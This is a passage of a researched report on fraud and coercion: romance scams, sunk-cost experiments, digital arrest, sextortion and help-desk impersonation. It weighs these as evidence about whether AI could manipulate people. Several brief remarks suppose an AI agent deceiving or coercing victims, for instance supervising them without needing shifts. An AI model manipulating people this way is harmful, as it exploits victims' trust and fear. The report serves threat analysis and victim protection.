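Lloyds' latest figures show reports of romance scams rising faster than average among young adults, but older victims still lose the most money. In the year to August 2026, reports rose by 59% among customers aged 18 to 24 and by 39% among those aged 25 to 34, compared with 24% overall, according to Hits Radio's *Surge in reports of romance scams among Gen Z*. Victims over 65 accounted for 55% of the money lost, and those aged 75 to 84 had the highest average loss, at £9,051.

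The published growth rates do not show how many young victims there were, so a large percentage increase may have started from a small number. A year earlier, Lloyds had reported a jump among the over-55s, and people aged 55 to 64 were the largest group of victims, at 20%, according to The Independent. At another British bank, people over 55 made up 58% of romance fraud cases, according to TSB's *Money sent to romance scammers jumps 37 percent in a year* (2026). So young people are not yet the typical victims of romance fraud, but they are still at risk. In a January 2026 survey for Britain's Money and Pensions Service that tested whether people could spot a romance scam, young single men were the group most likely to miss the signs. The survey did not measure whether anyone had deceived them.

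Studies of investment fraud rarely find that victims are naive. The *Investor Fraud Study* (2006), done for an American investor education foundation, found that victims scored higher than non-victims on questions about finance and were more likely to be men, married and relatively well off. Victims of lottery fraud were closer to the stereotype of a naive victim, since they were more likely to be older women who lived alone. Some investors may have learned about finance only after losing their money, which could explain their higher scores, but Shan Hanes was already running a bank when he lost money to investment fraud.

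The profile of victims also depends on whom fraudsters choose to target. Pig-butchering gangs drop people who have little money, so their victims would be richer than average even if rich people were no easier to deceive than anyone else.

Romance scam victims are not all naive either. Whitty (2018) found that they tended to be middle-aged, well-educated women and scored higher than others on impulsiveness. These traits may reflect who admits to being deceived as much as who is deceived. Tom Buchanan and Whitty (2014) found that victims were more inclined to idealise a romantic partner, but loneliness did not clearly set them apart.

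There is better evidence that loneliness is a risk factor for fraud among older people when it is combined with depression. Peter Lichtenberg, Laurie Stickney and Daniel Paulson (2013) studied 4,400 older Americans, of whom 4.5% said they had been victims of fraud in the past five years. The figure was 14% among the most depressed and least socially satisfied, compared with 4.1% for everyone else. That is a large difference, but 86% of the vulnerable group still reported no fraud. The percentages also imply that this group made up only about 4% of the sample and about one in eight victims, so these two traits would not have identified most victims.

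Failing memory and judgement may make people more vulnerable to scams than age itself does. Patricia Boyle and colleagues (2019) followed 935 older people who did not have dementia, and found that those who were less wary of scams were more likely to develop it later. The study did not measure losses to scams, but its results suggest that being less wary can be an early symptom of dementia. If so, a person who has been prudent all their life may become an easier target without anyone noticing.

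### What an average says about one person

A low average rate means that a person who receives one ordinary scam message will very probably ignore it, but it is less informative about their lifetime risk. If 5.4% of older people are victims each year, the share who are victims at least once in 20 years would be about 67% if each year's victims were a fresh random draw, and 5.4% if they were the same people every year. The true share must be between these figures, since some people are repeat victims, but few studies follow the same people for long enough to estimate it.

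People may also be vulnerable to different frauds. Herley imagines 10,000 kinds of fraud, each of which works on only one person in 10,000. Everyone could then be vulnerable to one of them, yet scammers who couldn't tell which story to try on whom would find it profitable to deceive fewer than 1% of people. A low rate of victims is therefore compatible with everyone having such a weakness, as long as fraudsters can't find out what it is, though the example doesn't show that everyone has one.

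Fraudsters also give up quickly on most people, so the rates mainly measure how often fraud works when the fraudster makes little effort. A man Whitty interviewed saw through one romance scammer in two weeks but still believed in another who had waited more than a year. But no study shows that enough patience would work on everybody. No ethics committee would allow researchers to test this by spending months trying to defraud a random sample of people.

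## Why victims keep paying and resist rescue

Some victims keep paying after others warn them, and even after finding good evidence of the fraud themselves. Jean Booth, a 43-year-old American, had recently divorced and then lost her government job when a man calling himself Donnie messaged her on a dating site in January 2025. He said he was a soldier in the Middle East with a small daughter. They never met or spoke on the phone, but over 237 days she sent him more than $90,000. The Associated Press followed Booth for a year and reviewed more than 10,000 messages, so its account, *'I want to cry, I want to vomit'* (Linderman, 2026), relies less on memory than Whitty's interviews did.

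The table sets some of Booth's payments beside what she already knew when she made them.

| When | What Booth knew | What she then paid |
|---|---|---|
| February | Her best friend had told her to be careful, and Donnie had just done what people had warned her about | $7,800 |
| Late March | He would not give her his address, and she told him that money seemed to be the main thing he wanted | $7,600 |
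| April | A woman who had exchanged messages with him said he sounded like a scammer, and Booth had traced his photographs to another man | about $9,000 |
| Around June | She had met another victim, joined a support group and reported him to the police | $5,000 |
| August | He had failed to arrive yet again, and part of her knew that he did not exist | $5,000 |

Booth never broke off the relationship, but Donnie began to withdraw once she had nothing left. The case is relevant to AI manipulation because it shows that a deceiver can keep influencing someone who has largely seen through the deception.

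### Five reasons to keep paying

Escalation of commitment means putting more into a failing course of action because of what one has already put in. *The Psychology of Sunk Cost* (Arkes and Blumer, 1985) defines the closely related sunk-cost effect as a greater tendency to continue something after investing money, effort or time in it. Research on escalation usually adds a role for personal responsibility, because people persist partly to justify a decision they made themselves.

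Three other motives can produce the same behaviour. A victim who hopes to recover her money may pay a fee that she thinks will release it. She may also keep paying out of shame, because stopping would mean admitting that she was fooled, the humiliation that Goffman's "cooler" tries to soften. Or she may be attached to the fraudster and pay because someone she loves seems to be in trouble.

Booth seems to have had most of these motives. Donnie had asked her to move into his home, so she had not looked for a new one, and by late April she needed his story to be true. She complained to him about hearing how stupid she was "from every single person in your life", and such blunt warnings probably made it harder for her to admit that her friends were right. She also loved him and told him so.

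Victims with different motives need different help. Proof that the money is gone should stop someone who is paying only to get it back, but it would do little to stop someone who is paying to keep a loved one safe.

### Experiments on escalation and sunk costs

In Barry Staw's 1976 experiment, business students played the financial officer of a struggling company. Some chose which of two divisions should receive an extra $10 million, while others learned that someone else had chosen. All then saw five years of results and divided another $20 million between the divisions. Students who had chosen the failing division themselves gave it about $13 million, compared with about $9 million when someone else had chosen it.

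Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers (2021), in *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection*, repeated the experiment with 365 Polish speakers and found no such effect. Participants gave more to whichever division was doing better, regardless of who had made the first choice. But the researchers left out a step in which Staw had asked students to justify that choice. This omission could matter for fraud, since victims like Booth may spend months defending their choice to friends. A later preregistered study, *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), found partial support for Staw.

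Arkes and Blumer tested the sunk-cost effect by randomly giving discounts to some of the first 60 people who bought season tickets at Ohio University's theatre. Over the first five plays, people who had paid the full $15 used 4.11 tickets on average, compared with 3.32 for those who got $2 off and 3.29 for those who got $7 off. Over the last five plays, the groups did not differ reliably. The study was small, and the two discounts had about the same effect, though the larger one should have had more if people respond to the amount they have spent.

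In their questionnaires, 41 of 48 students who imagined having already spent $9 million on a plane would have spent the last $1 million to finish it, although a rival was already selling a better one. Only 10 of 60 would have spent $1 million to start the same project. In another test, students who imagined the earlier spending gave the plane a 41% chance of financial success, while the others gave it 34%. Having spent money may make people more optimistic, though the researchers could not tell whether the optimism led to the decision to spend more or followed from it.

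In *Evaluating the Sunk Cost Effect* (Ronayne, Sgroi and Tuckwell, 2020), people worked to earn a lottery ticket and were then offered a clearly better one in exchange. Only 23% refused, and the paper attributes about a third of the sunk cost effect to people's tendency to overvalue what they own.

Earlier wins may also keep victims paying. *A learning-based explanation of escalation of commitment, sunk cost, and entrapment*, a Purdue University dissertation, describes an experiment in which people invested in a stock that eventually only lost value. Only those who had first seen an irregular mixture of gains and losses kept investing more. They had learned that a loss could precede a gain, whereas people who had seen steady gains could tell at once that the pattern had changed. Fraudsters who mix setbacks with apparent profits may teach their victims the same lesson.

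### Repeat victims in the fraudsters' own records

The US Postal Inspection Service has seized the customer databases of four fraudulent businesses, two that sold fake psychic readings and two that ran fake lotteries or prize draws. In *Mass Marketing Elder Fraud Intervention*, Langton, Preble and colleagues (2023) linked the records and found 1,383,755 victims who had made nearly 11.9 million payments between 1999 and 2018. The records include victims who never complained to anyone.

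About 62% of the victims paid more than once. The 9% who paid more than 20 times made an average of 59 payments each and supplied 62% of the $347 million that the businesses took, while the 38% who paid only once supplied 3%.

Victims paid more often over time, but the amounts did not keep rising as they should if victims were raising their stakes to win back their losses. The average gap between payments shrank from 201 days after the first to 20 days after the twentieth. Payments to the prize schemes averaged $24 the first time, $22 the second and $25 after the twentieth. Payments to the psychics rose from $20 to $32 and then only to about $37.

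This may be a habit that gets stronger, or it may have either of two other explanations. Only frequent payers reach a twenty-first payment, so they may have paid more often from the start. Fraudsters also sell one another lists of people who have paid, so repeat victims get more letters. According to the National Institute of Justice's *Insights Into Mail Fraud Come From Scammers’ Own Records* (2025), the databases leave out letters that people ignored. Without that information, nobody can tell whether these victims became easier to persuade or just received more letters.

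The same problem affects comparisons by age. DeLiema, Langton and colleagues (2024), in *Fraud victimization across the lifespan*, found that, compared with victims in their 50s, those in their 70s and 80s were 9% more likely to pay again and those aged 18 to 29 were 24% less likely. This may be because older people received more letters.

### How fraudsters prepare victims for warnings

A fraudster can weaken a warning in advance by giving the victim a reason to distrust the people likely to give it. Donnie told Booth that the friends and sisters who doubted him were the same people who had supported her unhappy marriage, and she began avoiding them. When she found another of his victims, Elizabeth, he told each woman that the other was crazy.

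He also treated requests for proof as a lack of love. After Booth asked whether he mainly wanted her money, he replied, "How can you love a man and not believe him?" and she apologised. When she demanded a photograph with the time on it, he said she was "spiraling", and she sent the money without getting the photograph.

Fraudsters commonly coach victims to lie to their banks as well, for example that a payment is for building work. To justify the lie, they may claim that banks obstruct good investments or that a dishonest bank employee is under investigation. The lie makes the bank's questions useless. It also gives the victim something to hide from people who could help, much as the big-store victim's own dishonesty did.

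An invented example shows why this preparation works. Suppose a woman thinks there is a 20% chance that her online boyfriend is a scammer, and then her sister says that he is. If the woman thinks her sister would object to 90% of scammers but only 10% of honest men, the warning should raise her estimate to about 69%. But if the boyfriend has persuaded her that her sister would object to 80% of honest men too, then even if she listens carefully and reasons correctly, the warning should raise her estimate only to about 22%.

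### Are these victims irrational?

Each payment may be reasonable given what the victim believes at the time, although many people would call Booth's payments irrational. Suppose a victim would value the relationship at $50,000 if it were real, and must pay $5,000 each time to keep it. Paying makes sense to her as long as she thinks there is more than a 10% chance that the man is genuine.

Suppose she starts at 80%. She thinks an honest soldier would break half of his promises to come home, while a scammer would break them all. After each broken promise, her estimate should fall as follows:

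| Broken promises | Chance that he is genuine | Worth paying $5,000? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | Yes |
| 1 | 67% | Yes |
| 2 | 50% | Yes |
| 3 | 33% | Yes |
| 4 | 20% | Yes |
| 5 | 11% | Yes |
| 6 | 6% | No |

She could reason without error and still pay $30,000 before stopping. The usual advice to ignore sunk costs would not help, because she is already considering only the next payment. Setting a firm limit on the total in advance would protect her better.

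This account fits Booth's early payments quite well, but not the later ones. By May she had seen the wedding photographs of the man whose pictures Donnie was using, and had sat with another woman who thought he was hers. An impartial person would have put the chance that he was genuine close to zero. But Booth stood to lose her home and her future along with him, which gave her strong reasons not to weigh the evidence impartially. She didn't think she was choosing well either, and in August she said, "I'm at war with myself."

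She may also have been paying for daily affection, which she did receive. In October she sent $400 to another man, who had already admitted to posing as an Englishman to deceive women. She told friends that it was sometimes nice to be called beautiful. Wanting affection makes the $400 understandable, but it is a much weaker defence of giving away her rent.

### Recovery scams

In a recovery scam, a fraudster offers to get back money the victim has already lost, usually for a fee. The criminals pose as law firms or government officials, and some have impersonated staff of the FBI's own complaint centre. The FBI received more than 10,500 complaints about these scams in 2025, with losses of about $1.4 billion, according to ASIS's *Half of 2025 U.S. Fraud Losses Were Linked to Cryptocurrency Scams*. That averages about $133,000 per complaint, which is more than for cryptocurrency investment fraud,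 so some victims may have included their original losses in the total.

The offer is tempting partly because the fee, like a pig-butchering gang's "release fee", can look small beside the money it is supposed to bring back. Real recoveries also happen. In 2025 the FBI tried to stop payments in 3,900 cases and froze $679 million of the $1.16 billion that criminals had tried to steal, or 58%. Someone had raised the alarm in time in these cases, so the rate for all victims must be much lower.

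### What has been shown to stop payments

Since January 2024, FBI agents have been identifying victims of cryptocurrency investment scams and telling them they are being defrauded. Of the 3,780 victims they notified in 2025, 78% did not know they were being scammed. So Booth, who half knew, may not be typical, and the first obstacle for most victims is that nobody credible has told them.

The FBI estimates that the calls saved those victims about $226 million, or roughly $60,000 each. One victim was about to sell her house to invest $500,000. But the FBI had no comparison group, so it must have guessed what people would otherwise have paid. It also does not report how many kept paying after the call. Learning the truth can be dangerous too, and agents referred 38 of the victims for suicide intervention.

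The best evidence on warnings comes from a randomised trial by Langton and colleagues. Postal inspectors had intercepted payments to mail scammers, and the researchers used the return addresses to contact the victims. One group received a letter explaining that they had paid a scammer. A second group received the same letter, then several more mailings urging them to become "fraud fighters". A control group received no warning.

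| Group | Households | Paid a mail scam again within about four months |
|---|---|---|
| No warning | 766 | 28.6% |
| One letter | 763 | 26.2% |
| Letter and repeated mailings | 724 | 23.5% |

The difference between sending one letter and sending none is small enough to be chance. *Calling All Fraud Fighters!* (Langton, DeLiema and colleagues, 2026), the published version of the study, reports that repeated mailings reduced the share of households that paid again by five percentage points. Chance alone would produce a difference that large only about 3% of the time. About 20 households must receive the mailings to stop one from paying again, and nearly a quarter of those that received them still paid. Some of the benefit may fade once the mailings stop, because they continued during part of the monitoring period.

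The researchers designed the Fraud Fighter campaign to make people feel capable rather than foolish. *The effectiveness of a Fraud Fighter counter-messaging campaign* (Langton and DeLiema, 2025) advises against language that blames victims in a summary for social workers. Booth's reaction to being called stupid supports this sensible advice, but the trial did not compare kind warnings with harsh ones.

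Evidence on personal visits is weaker. Postal inspectors visit victims at home and specialists telephone them, but the service has lacked the means to evaluate this work systematically. Booth's experience with peer support is discouraging. She enrolled in a ten-week group, wondered whether she belonged there, and texted Donnie goodnight after the meeting. One case cannot show that such groups fail, and the people who join them may be those who find it hardest to stop.

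A warning seems easier to accept when the victim has no bond with the fraudster. Days after she met Booth, Elizabeth got a call from a man who said there was a warrant for her arrest and sent her to buy $700 in gift cards. A cashier told her to hang up. She then changed her phone number, which also ended her contact with Donnie.

Banks can count the customers who abandon a payment after a warning, but that count overstates the benefit if some of them send the money another way. Delaying the payment gives relatives and police time to act, but it also gives the fraudster more time to pressure the victim. Booth cried for two days before her first payment while Donnie berated her for doubting him, and then she apologised and paid.

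Since October 2024, British banks have had to reimburse most people who are tricked by fraudsters into making a bank transfer, up to £85,000. This gives banks a strong reason to stop suspicious payments, but it might also make some customers less careful. Comparing losses before and after the change can't show which effect is larger, because banks also gained the power to hold suspicious payments for longer that same month. The rule doesn't cover transfers abroad or payments to an account the victim controls, such as the cryptocurrency wallet in his own name that Shan Hanes sent his bank's money to.

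## Control by fear: digital arrest and sextortion

Jean Booth kept paying a man she half knew to be a fraud because she wanted the relationship to be real. Victims of sextortion and digital arrest want to get away from the fraudster almost as soon as the fraud begins, but they pay because they believe they can't escape. In a digital arrest, criminals pose as police and keep the victim under watch by video.

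Digital arrest and sextortion are both forms of coercion. In a digital arrest, the fake policeman cannot arrest anyone, so the victim would be free once she learned he was an impostor. In sextortion, the blackmailer often does have an intimate picture and could publish it, so knowing the truth does not free the victim.

### How a digital arrest works

The term "digital arrest" comes from India, where police have no power to arrest anyone by video call. Rediff's *187 bank transfers in 6 months* (2025) describes one of the largest known cases. In September 2024, a 57-year-old software engineer in Bengaluru took a call from someone claiming to work for the courier DHL. The caller said a parcel in her name contained passports, credit cards and the drug MDMA, then transferred her to people posing as officers of the Central Bureau of Investigation (CBI), India's federal investigating agency. They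 warned her not to contact the police, because criminals were watching her home. She kept silent because she feared for her family and her son's coming wedding.

The impostors told her to install Skype and stay on video. One man watched her for two days and another for a week, while a third, posing as a senior officer, was in touch daily. They demanded that she have her assets "verified", and sent forged letters to make this look official. Later they asked for a "surety" and "taxes". On 1 December, days before her son's engagement, they sent a letter clearing her, but they went on demanding fees and postponing her refund until 26 March 2025, when they stopped replying. She had made 187 transfers worth 318 million rupees. (A hundred million rupees is a little over $1 million.)

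Other cases follow a similar order. *Digital Arrest Scams* (Mehta, 2026) describes a professor whom callers in 2023 falsely linked to the money-laundering case against Naresh Goyal, the founder of Jet Airways. Fraudsters used the same case against a couple in Surat, according to Prokerala's *Gujarat couple digitally arrested for five days defrauded of Rs 13 lakh* (2026). The Goyal case is real, so a victim who looked it up would have found genuine news reports. These would have confirmed only a detail of the story, like the afternoon newspaper in the wire.

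The fraudsters also impersonate official institutions. The Surat couple received letters supposedly from the central bank and the Supreme Court, and an identity card with police logos. In Bhopal, an elderly couple appeared before a fake judge on a video call, according to the Free Press Journal's *Bhopal Elderly Couple Kept Under ‘Digital Arrest’ For 2 Months* (2026). A 78-year-old retired Delhi banker believed for 31 days that he was a terror suspect, and dealt with people posing as police, financial investigators and the Supreme Court, according to Mathrubhumi, an Indian news outlet.

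Constant surveillance makes it hard for victims to ask anyone for advice. Scammers made a doctor in Gandhinagar stay on video and share her location even while travelling. The camera may also strengthen the fake officer's authority, as the experimenter's presence did in Milgram's studies, but nobody has tested this.

The fraudsters rarely present the payments as a fine or a bribe. They told the doctor to "park" her assets during the investigation and told the professor that her money needed "digital verification", so both women could think of the transfers as temporary. An innocent person may accept such a demand more readily than a guilty one, because she expects the check to clear her.

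| Victim | Duration | Loss (million rupees) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software engineer, Bengaluru | 77 days until the "clearance letter", then almost four months of further demands | 318 | Rediff |
| Retired banker, Delhi | 31 days | 230 | Mathrubhumi |
| Doctor, Gandhinagar | 15 March to 25 June | 192 | Mehta |
| Professor, BITS Pilani | More than three months | 77 | Mehta |
| Couple, Bhopal | Nearly two months | 2.2 | Free Press Journal |
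| Couple, Surat | Five days | 1.3 | Prokerala |

Some cases are short. *Why online scams are on the rise in India* (Kapoor, 2024) describes a 37-year-old writer in Delhi who lost nearly everything in her bank accounts within two hours.

### How common it is, and what India has done

Complaints have fallen sharply since 2024. The table combines annual and half-year figures from Roy's *Supreme Court issues directions to curb digital arrest scams* with a later total from Hindustan Times' *Supreme Court seeks bank liability for digital arrest fraud losses* (2026).

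| Period | Complaints | Average per month |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 123,672 | 10,306 |
| 2025 | 58,249 | 4,854 |
| January to June 2026 | 16,377 | 2,730 |
| July and August 2026 | 5,551 | 2,776 |

The last row is approximate because it is the difference between two official totals, but it suggests the decline had stopped by the summer. The figures don't show why complaints fell. People may have learned from publicity to hang up, or criminals may have moved to other frauds.

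The complaints from the first eight months of 2026 involved about 6.47 billion rupees, an average of roughly 295,000 rupees each (a little over $3,000). The Bengaluru engineer lost about a thousand times that average. Newspapers report the extreme cases, so the months-long arrests don't show what usually happens.

India's Supreme Court took up digital arrest scams on its own initiative in October 2025, after an elderly couple wrote to it (Mohanty, 2026, *SC issues 13-point directions to fight digital arrest scams*). In July 2026 the Chief Justice suggested making digital arrest a separate offence, and the government's lawyers said a draft bill might cover it (The Pioneer, 2026, *SC asks Union Gov to consider defining digital arrest in criminal law*). In August the court gave the central bank four weeks to write a procedure for handling accounts that criminals use to move stolen money. On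 30 November it ordered banks to return frozen money within 48 hours of a refund order (Mohanty, 2026, *Digital arrest scams*).

The court also asked the central bank to consider "velocity checks", which look for unusually rapid transfers. These could be very useful against this fraud, because a bank may be the only outsider able to notice it while the victim is too frightened to speak.

The CBI normally takes cases with losses of at least 100 million rupees. A government committee has suggested that it combine smaller cases when the same network is responsible. In one investigation, the CBI identified 238 victims and searched 93 locations. In September 2026, it announced searches at 89 locations and the arrest of three people who allegedly received or moved the money. The people on the video calls are harder to arrest. Police suspect, for example, that the gang behind the doctor's case was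 based in Cambodia.

### Strip-search hoaxes and virtual kidnappings

Between the 1990s and 2004, a caller posing as a police officer phoned American restaurants and shops and persuaded managers to detain and strip-search employees. The Louisville *Courier-Journal* counted about 70 such calls. The Kentucky Court of Appeals described the best-documented case in *McDonald's Corp. v. Ogborn* (2009). The caller accused an 18-year-old employee of theft, and an assistant manager, Donna Summers, held her in an office for more than three hours. On the caller's orders, Summers strip-searched her, and Summers's fiancé later sexually assaulted her.

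The employee was afraid of jail and of losing her job. Summers seems to have acted more from obedience than from fear, since she believed she was helping the police. The caller used her to frighten the employee. He had no forged letters or video, and he didn't ask for money.

The known calls can't show how often the hoax worked, because managers who hung up had less reason to report the call. No court ever established who the caller was. Prosecutors tried a Florida man for the Kentucky call, but a jury acquitted him in 2006.

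Virtual kidnapping resembles digital arrest more closely. Police in New South Wales, Australia, confirmed eight cases in the first seven months of 2020, with ransoms totalling A$3.2 million. Mandarin-speaking callers told Chinese students that they were suspects in a crime in China. The callers persuaded some students to cut off contact with their families, rent a hotel room and pose for pictures as hostages. The criminals then sent the pictures to the parents and demanded a ransom.

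In December 2023, police in Utah found a 17-year-old Chinese exchange student alone in a tent in the snowy mountains. He had gone there because callers had threatened his family. His parents in China had received a picture that seemed to show him in captivity, and had paid about $80,000.

In these cases the student thinks that silence protects the parents, and the parents take the silence as proof of a kidnapping. The criminals don't need a guard or a building to hold the student, but the deception depends on keeping the student and parents from speaking freely to each other.

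### Sextortion: from intimacy to threat

Sextortion predates its current use by organised criminals and takes other forms too. Ray and Henry (2024), in *Sextortion*, reviewed 24 studies and found that 0.7% to 5.0% of young people and 4.0% to 18.7% of adults had experienced it, depending on the survey. The offender was more often a partner or someone else the victim knew than a stranger. Offenders may demand money, more images or sexual acts, or demand that the victim stop trying to leave the relationship.

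In financial sextortion, a stranger usually poses as an attractive young person and persuades the victim to exchange pictures. Offenders demand money immediately after getting a picture, according to the *2025 CyberTipline Report* from the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, which collects American reports of child exploitation. Threats sometimes come within minutes, according to ABC15, an Arizona television station. Unlike a pig-butchering gang, a blackmailer needs the victim's trust only until he has the first picture.

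Some blackmailers never receive an image from the victim. *Trends in Financial Sextortion* (2024), by the child-protection charity Thorn, examined reports made to NCMEC between 2020 and 2023. In 11% of the reports that explained where the images came from, the victim had sent nothing and the images were fake in some way. In another 6%, the offender had stolen images or hacked an account.

Thorn studied only victims under 18, and found that 90% of those it could identify were boys aged 14 to 17. Nearly half of the reports had links to Nigeria or Côte d'Ivoire. The offenders often repeated threats word for word to different children, which suggests they worked from scripts. They set countdowns and demanded constant contact, threatening to publish the picture if the child left the conversation. These tactics keep the victim from seeking help, much as the video call does in a digital arrest.

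NCMEC received more than 50,000 reports of financial sextortion in 2025, up from more than 36,000 in 2024 (NCMEC, 2026). Some of that increase may reflect changes in reporting rather than new crime. A 2024 law requires American platforms to report the online enticement of children, the category that includes sextortion, and Thorn found that changes in how quickly platforms sent reports could affect the totals. NCMEC knows of at least three dozen American teenage boys who took their own lives after becoming victims. NCJTC, an American criminal justice training centre, counts 36 such deaths since 2021. Both figures exclude deaths that nobody linked to the crime.

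### Does paying end the demands?

Paying often brings another demand, but nobody has a reliable estimate of how often. In Thorn's data, 27% of victims who mentioned paying said the demands continued. The true share is probably higher, because platforms sent most of the reports and may not have known what happened later. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection analysed more than 6,500 accounts on a support forum and found that complying generally led to frequent further demands. Those accounts may overstate the risk, since people whose blackmailer went away after one payment have less reason to post.

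Blackmailers have an incentive to demand money again from a victim who has paid. Suppose one threatened person in 20 pays, and half of those would pay again. A second demand is then ten times as likely to bring in money as a threat to someone new. Paying also gives the victim no lasting protection, because a blackmailer can't prove that he has deleted every copy.

Publishing the picture earns the blackmailer nothing directly, and it uses up the threat. Of 1,837 reports to NCMEC that named a platform where the offender threatened to publish, 102 included confirmation that he had shared images. This 6% doesn't measure how likely a blackmailer is to carry out the threat, because many reports don't include how the case ended. When offenders did share images, they tended to send them to the victim's friends and family, not to the wide public audience they often threatened.

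### Getting people to do more than pay

A fraudster who wants an action instead of money can use fear to get it quickly. The Kentucky caller needed one evening, and frightened students have staged their own kidnappings. In a survey of teenagers cited by NCJTC, about one in six victims had sent the blackmailer more sexual images. NCMEC received more than 3,000 reports in 2025 about violent online groups that push children to harm themselves or others.

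The strip-search calls are particularly relevant to the fifth premise of the argument about AI, because the caller used only a telephone to get people to detain and abuse a colleague, rather than hand over money. But he gave simple orders and could quickly learn whether Summers had obeyed. Fear works less well for tasks that need judgement or initiative, because a frightened person has good reason to do the minimum and look for a way out.

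Trust suits longer and less supervised tasks than fear does, because the victims want the fraudster's plan to succeed. Shan Hanes devised ways to take money from his own bank, and victims of romance fraud lie to their banks and defend the fraudster to their friends. The Bengaluru engineer wanted only to be cleared, and three men took turns supervising her. This labour limits how many people a gang can hold at once. A language model agent would not need shifts, though it would still have to be convincing on video.

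No study has directly compared control through trust with control through fear, and offenders can combine them, using trust to gain secrets and access, then fear to keep the victim obedient after the trust has gone. The Hitavada's *Digital arrest threats follows Rs 18 lakh online trading scam* (2026) reports that a Facebook friend drew a man into a fake trading venture, and threats of digital arrest followed. The FBI warned in 2025 that violent online groups often build a trusting or romantic relationship with a child before turning to coercion.

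### What ends the hold

In the Kentucky case, one telephone call to an outsider ended the hoax. A cook had refused to take part earlier, but the hoax continued. After a maintenance worker also refused, Summers rang her own manager, whom the caller had claimed to have on another line. The manager knew nothing about it. Summers had found a source that the caller didn't control, which the victims of the big store lacked.

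Being near other people does not have this effect. The doctor in Gandhinagar travelled during her false arrest, and the Bengaluru engineer attended to her son's engagement. Both dealt repeatedly with banks or lenders. An outsider can help only if the victim says what is happening or the outsider notices and asks. Even then, the victim may resist the warning, as Booth did. A victim desperate to escape might accept a warning more readily than one in love, but no trial has tested this.

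Missed deadlines are less effective at ending a scammer's control. The Bengaluru fraudsters promised a refund by February and then by March, and contact ended only when they went silent. Even then, the engineer waited until after her son's wedding in June to complain. In sextortion, a countdown that expires without consequences may show that the threat was empty, but the blackmailer can set another.

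Telling someone about a digital arrest can expose the lie behind the whole threat. In sextortion, a boy who tells his parents removes the threat to tell them, but the blackmailer can still send the picture to his classmates. Ray and Henry found that few victims seek help, because of shame, fear and low expectations of the police and platforms. NCMEC advises children to get help before deciding whether to pay. It also runs Take It Down, a free service that gives participating platforms a digital fingerprint of an image so that they can find and remove copies.

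## Deceiving organisations: help desks, invoices and impersonated executives

The man behind the American strip-search hoaxes could have used any manager who believed he was a policeman, not just Donna Summers. Criminals who break into companies by telephone work in much the same way, but they usually want a password or a payment.

Organisations are vulnerable to this because their staff must serve people they cannot see. A help-desk agent may work for a contractor in another country and never meet most of the employees who ring. Many ring because they have lost what would prove who they are, such as a password or the phone that receives their login codes, so the agent routinely makes exceptions to the normal login procedure. Accounts clerks have a similar problem when asked to update a supplier's bank details, because suppliers do change banks.

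Experience can also lead staff to believe that checks are a waste of time. Suppose a help desk receives 1,000 password reset requests a week, and one comes from an impostor. An agent who grants every request is right 99.9% of the time. An agent who turns away a genuine employee will get a complaint within the hour, but one who helps the impostor may never find out.

### Calls to the help desk

Pretexting is social engineering that relies on an invented identity and a plausible reason for the request. Okta's *Help desks targeted in social engineering campaign targeting HR applications*, an advisory from a company that sells login software, describes a common form. The caller poses as an employee and asks the help desk to reset a password. The attacker then registers a new device to approve logins to the account, so the extra check meant to protect it if the password is stolen no longer keeps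 the attacker out.

The most famous example, the September 2023 attack that disrupted the casino company MGM Resorts, is poorly documented. According to a story that spread within days, the attackers found an employee on LinkedIn, called the help desk and got in after a ten-minute conversation. *MGM Resorts incident* (2023), a post on the website DataBreaches, repeated the story, which supposedly came from a member of the ransomware group ALPHV. The site later questioned that origin, because ALPHV said it had not contacted anyone about the attack before its own statement of 14 September. MGM had not commented, so it is unclear what the caller asked for or which check was missing.

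The cost is much clearer. MGM Resorts (2023) told investors that the attack would reduce its earnings by about $100 million, on top of almost $10 million for consultants and lawyers. The filing does not explain how the attackers got in. Caesars, a rival casino company attacked at about the same time, told investors that its attackers had used social engineering against an outside IT support supplier, which makes the MGM story more plausible.

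Clorox, which makes cleaning products, is suing the contractor Cognizant for $380 million over a cyberattack in August 2023. Its complaint, which gives only Clorox's side, includes parts of three calls in which Cognizant's agents reset passwords without asking for an employee number or a manager's name, according to Insurance Journal's *Lawsuit Says Clorox Hackers Got Passwords Simply by Asking* (2025). In one, the caller says he has no password and can't connect, and the agent offers to provide one. Cognizant replies that Clorox hired it only for a narrow set of help-desk services, which it "reasonably performed". In March 2026 a California judge threw out a claim of intentional misrepresentation but let most of the suit go on, according to Atkins's *Cognizant Must Face Clorox's $380M Suit Over Login Sharing* (2026).

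The British retailer Marks and Spencer (M&S) discovered intruders in its systems on 19 April 2025, two days after they had entered. Its chairman, Archie Norman, told MPs on the Business and Trade Sub-Committee that the intruders had impersonated a particular person, whose details they had, and that their way in partly involved another company (*Oral evidence*, 2025). He did not say whether the intruders had called a help desk, or which check had failed. M&S could not take online orders for more than six weeks, according to TheIndustry.fashion's *M&S cyber attackers may have worked with Asia-based DragonForce, MPs hear* (2025). The company put the lost profit at about £300 million and hoped to recover up to half of it.

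Clorox and M&S each have a reason to describe the trick used against them as they do. Clorox says Cognizant "was not duped by any elaborate ploy", according to Security Boulevard's *Cognizant Agents Gave Hackers Passwords, Clorox Says in Lawsuit* (2025), and a simpler trick makes the contractor look more negligent. Norman called the M&S attack "sophisticated impersonation", which makes his company look less careless. He also said M&S had trebled its security staff to 80 over two or three years and doubled its security spending, so neglect is not an obvious explanation.

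Investigators and journalists have linked several of these attacks to Scattered Spider, a loose group of mostly young, English-speaking hackers. American prosecutors charged one alleged member, Thalha Jubair, over at least 120 intrusions and $115 million in ransom payments, according to the Justice Department's *United Kingdom National Charged in Connection with Multiple Cyber Attacks*. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reports that nearly all the attacks described in the complaint began with a call to a help desk to request a new password. Two victims paid more than half of the total, one $25 million and the other $36.2 million.

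A complaint against another alleged member, 19-year-old Peter Stokes, describes a single attack in more detail. In May 2025 callers posing as employees of a luxury jewellery retailer asked its help desk to reset their passwords and the devices that approved their logins. Within about three hours the attackers controlled three accounts, two of which belonged to IT administrators, according to the summary of the complaint in *The FBI wrote down the Scattered Spider playbook* (Cardiet, 2026). They copied at least 77 gigabytes of data before the retailer's security staff forced them out. The retailer refused to pay the $8 million they demanded but lost at least $2 million, according to the Justice Department's *Alleged Member of Criminal Cyber Hacking Group “Scattered Spider” Arrested in Finland*. Prosecutors have yet to prove any of this in court.

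These records describe calls that worked. They do not show how many agents asked an awkward question and ended the call, so they cannot be used to calculate a success rate.

### The attacks of 2026

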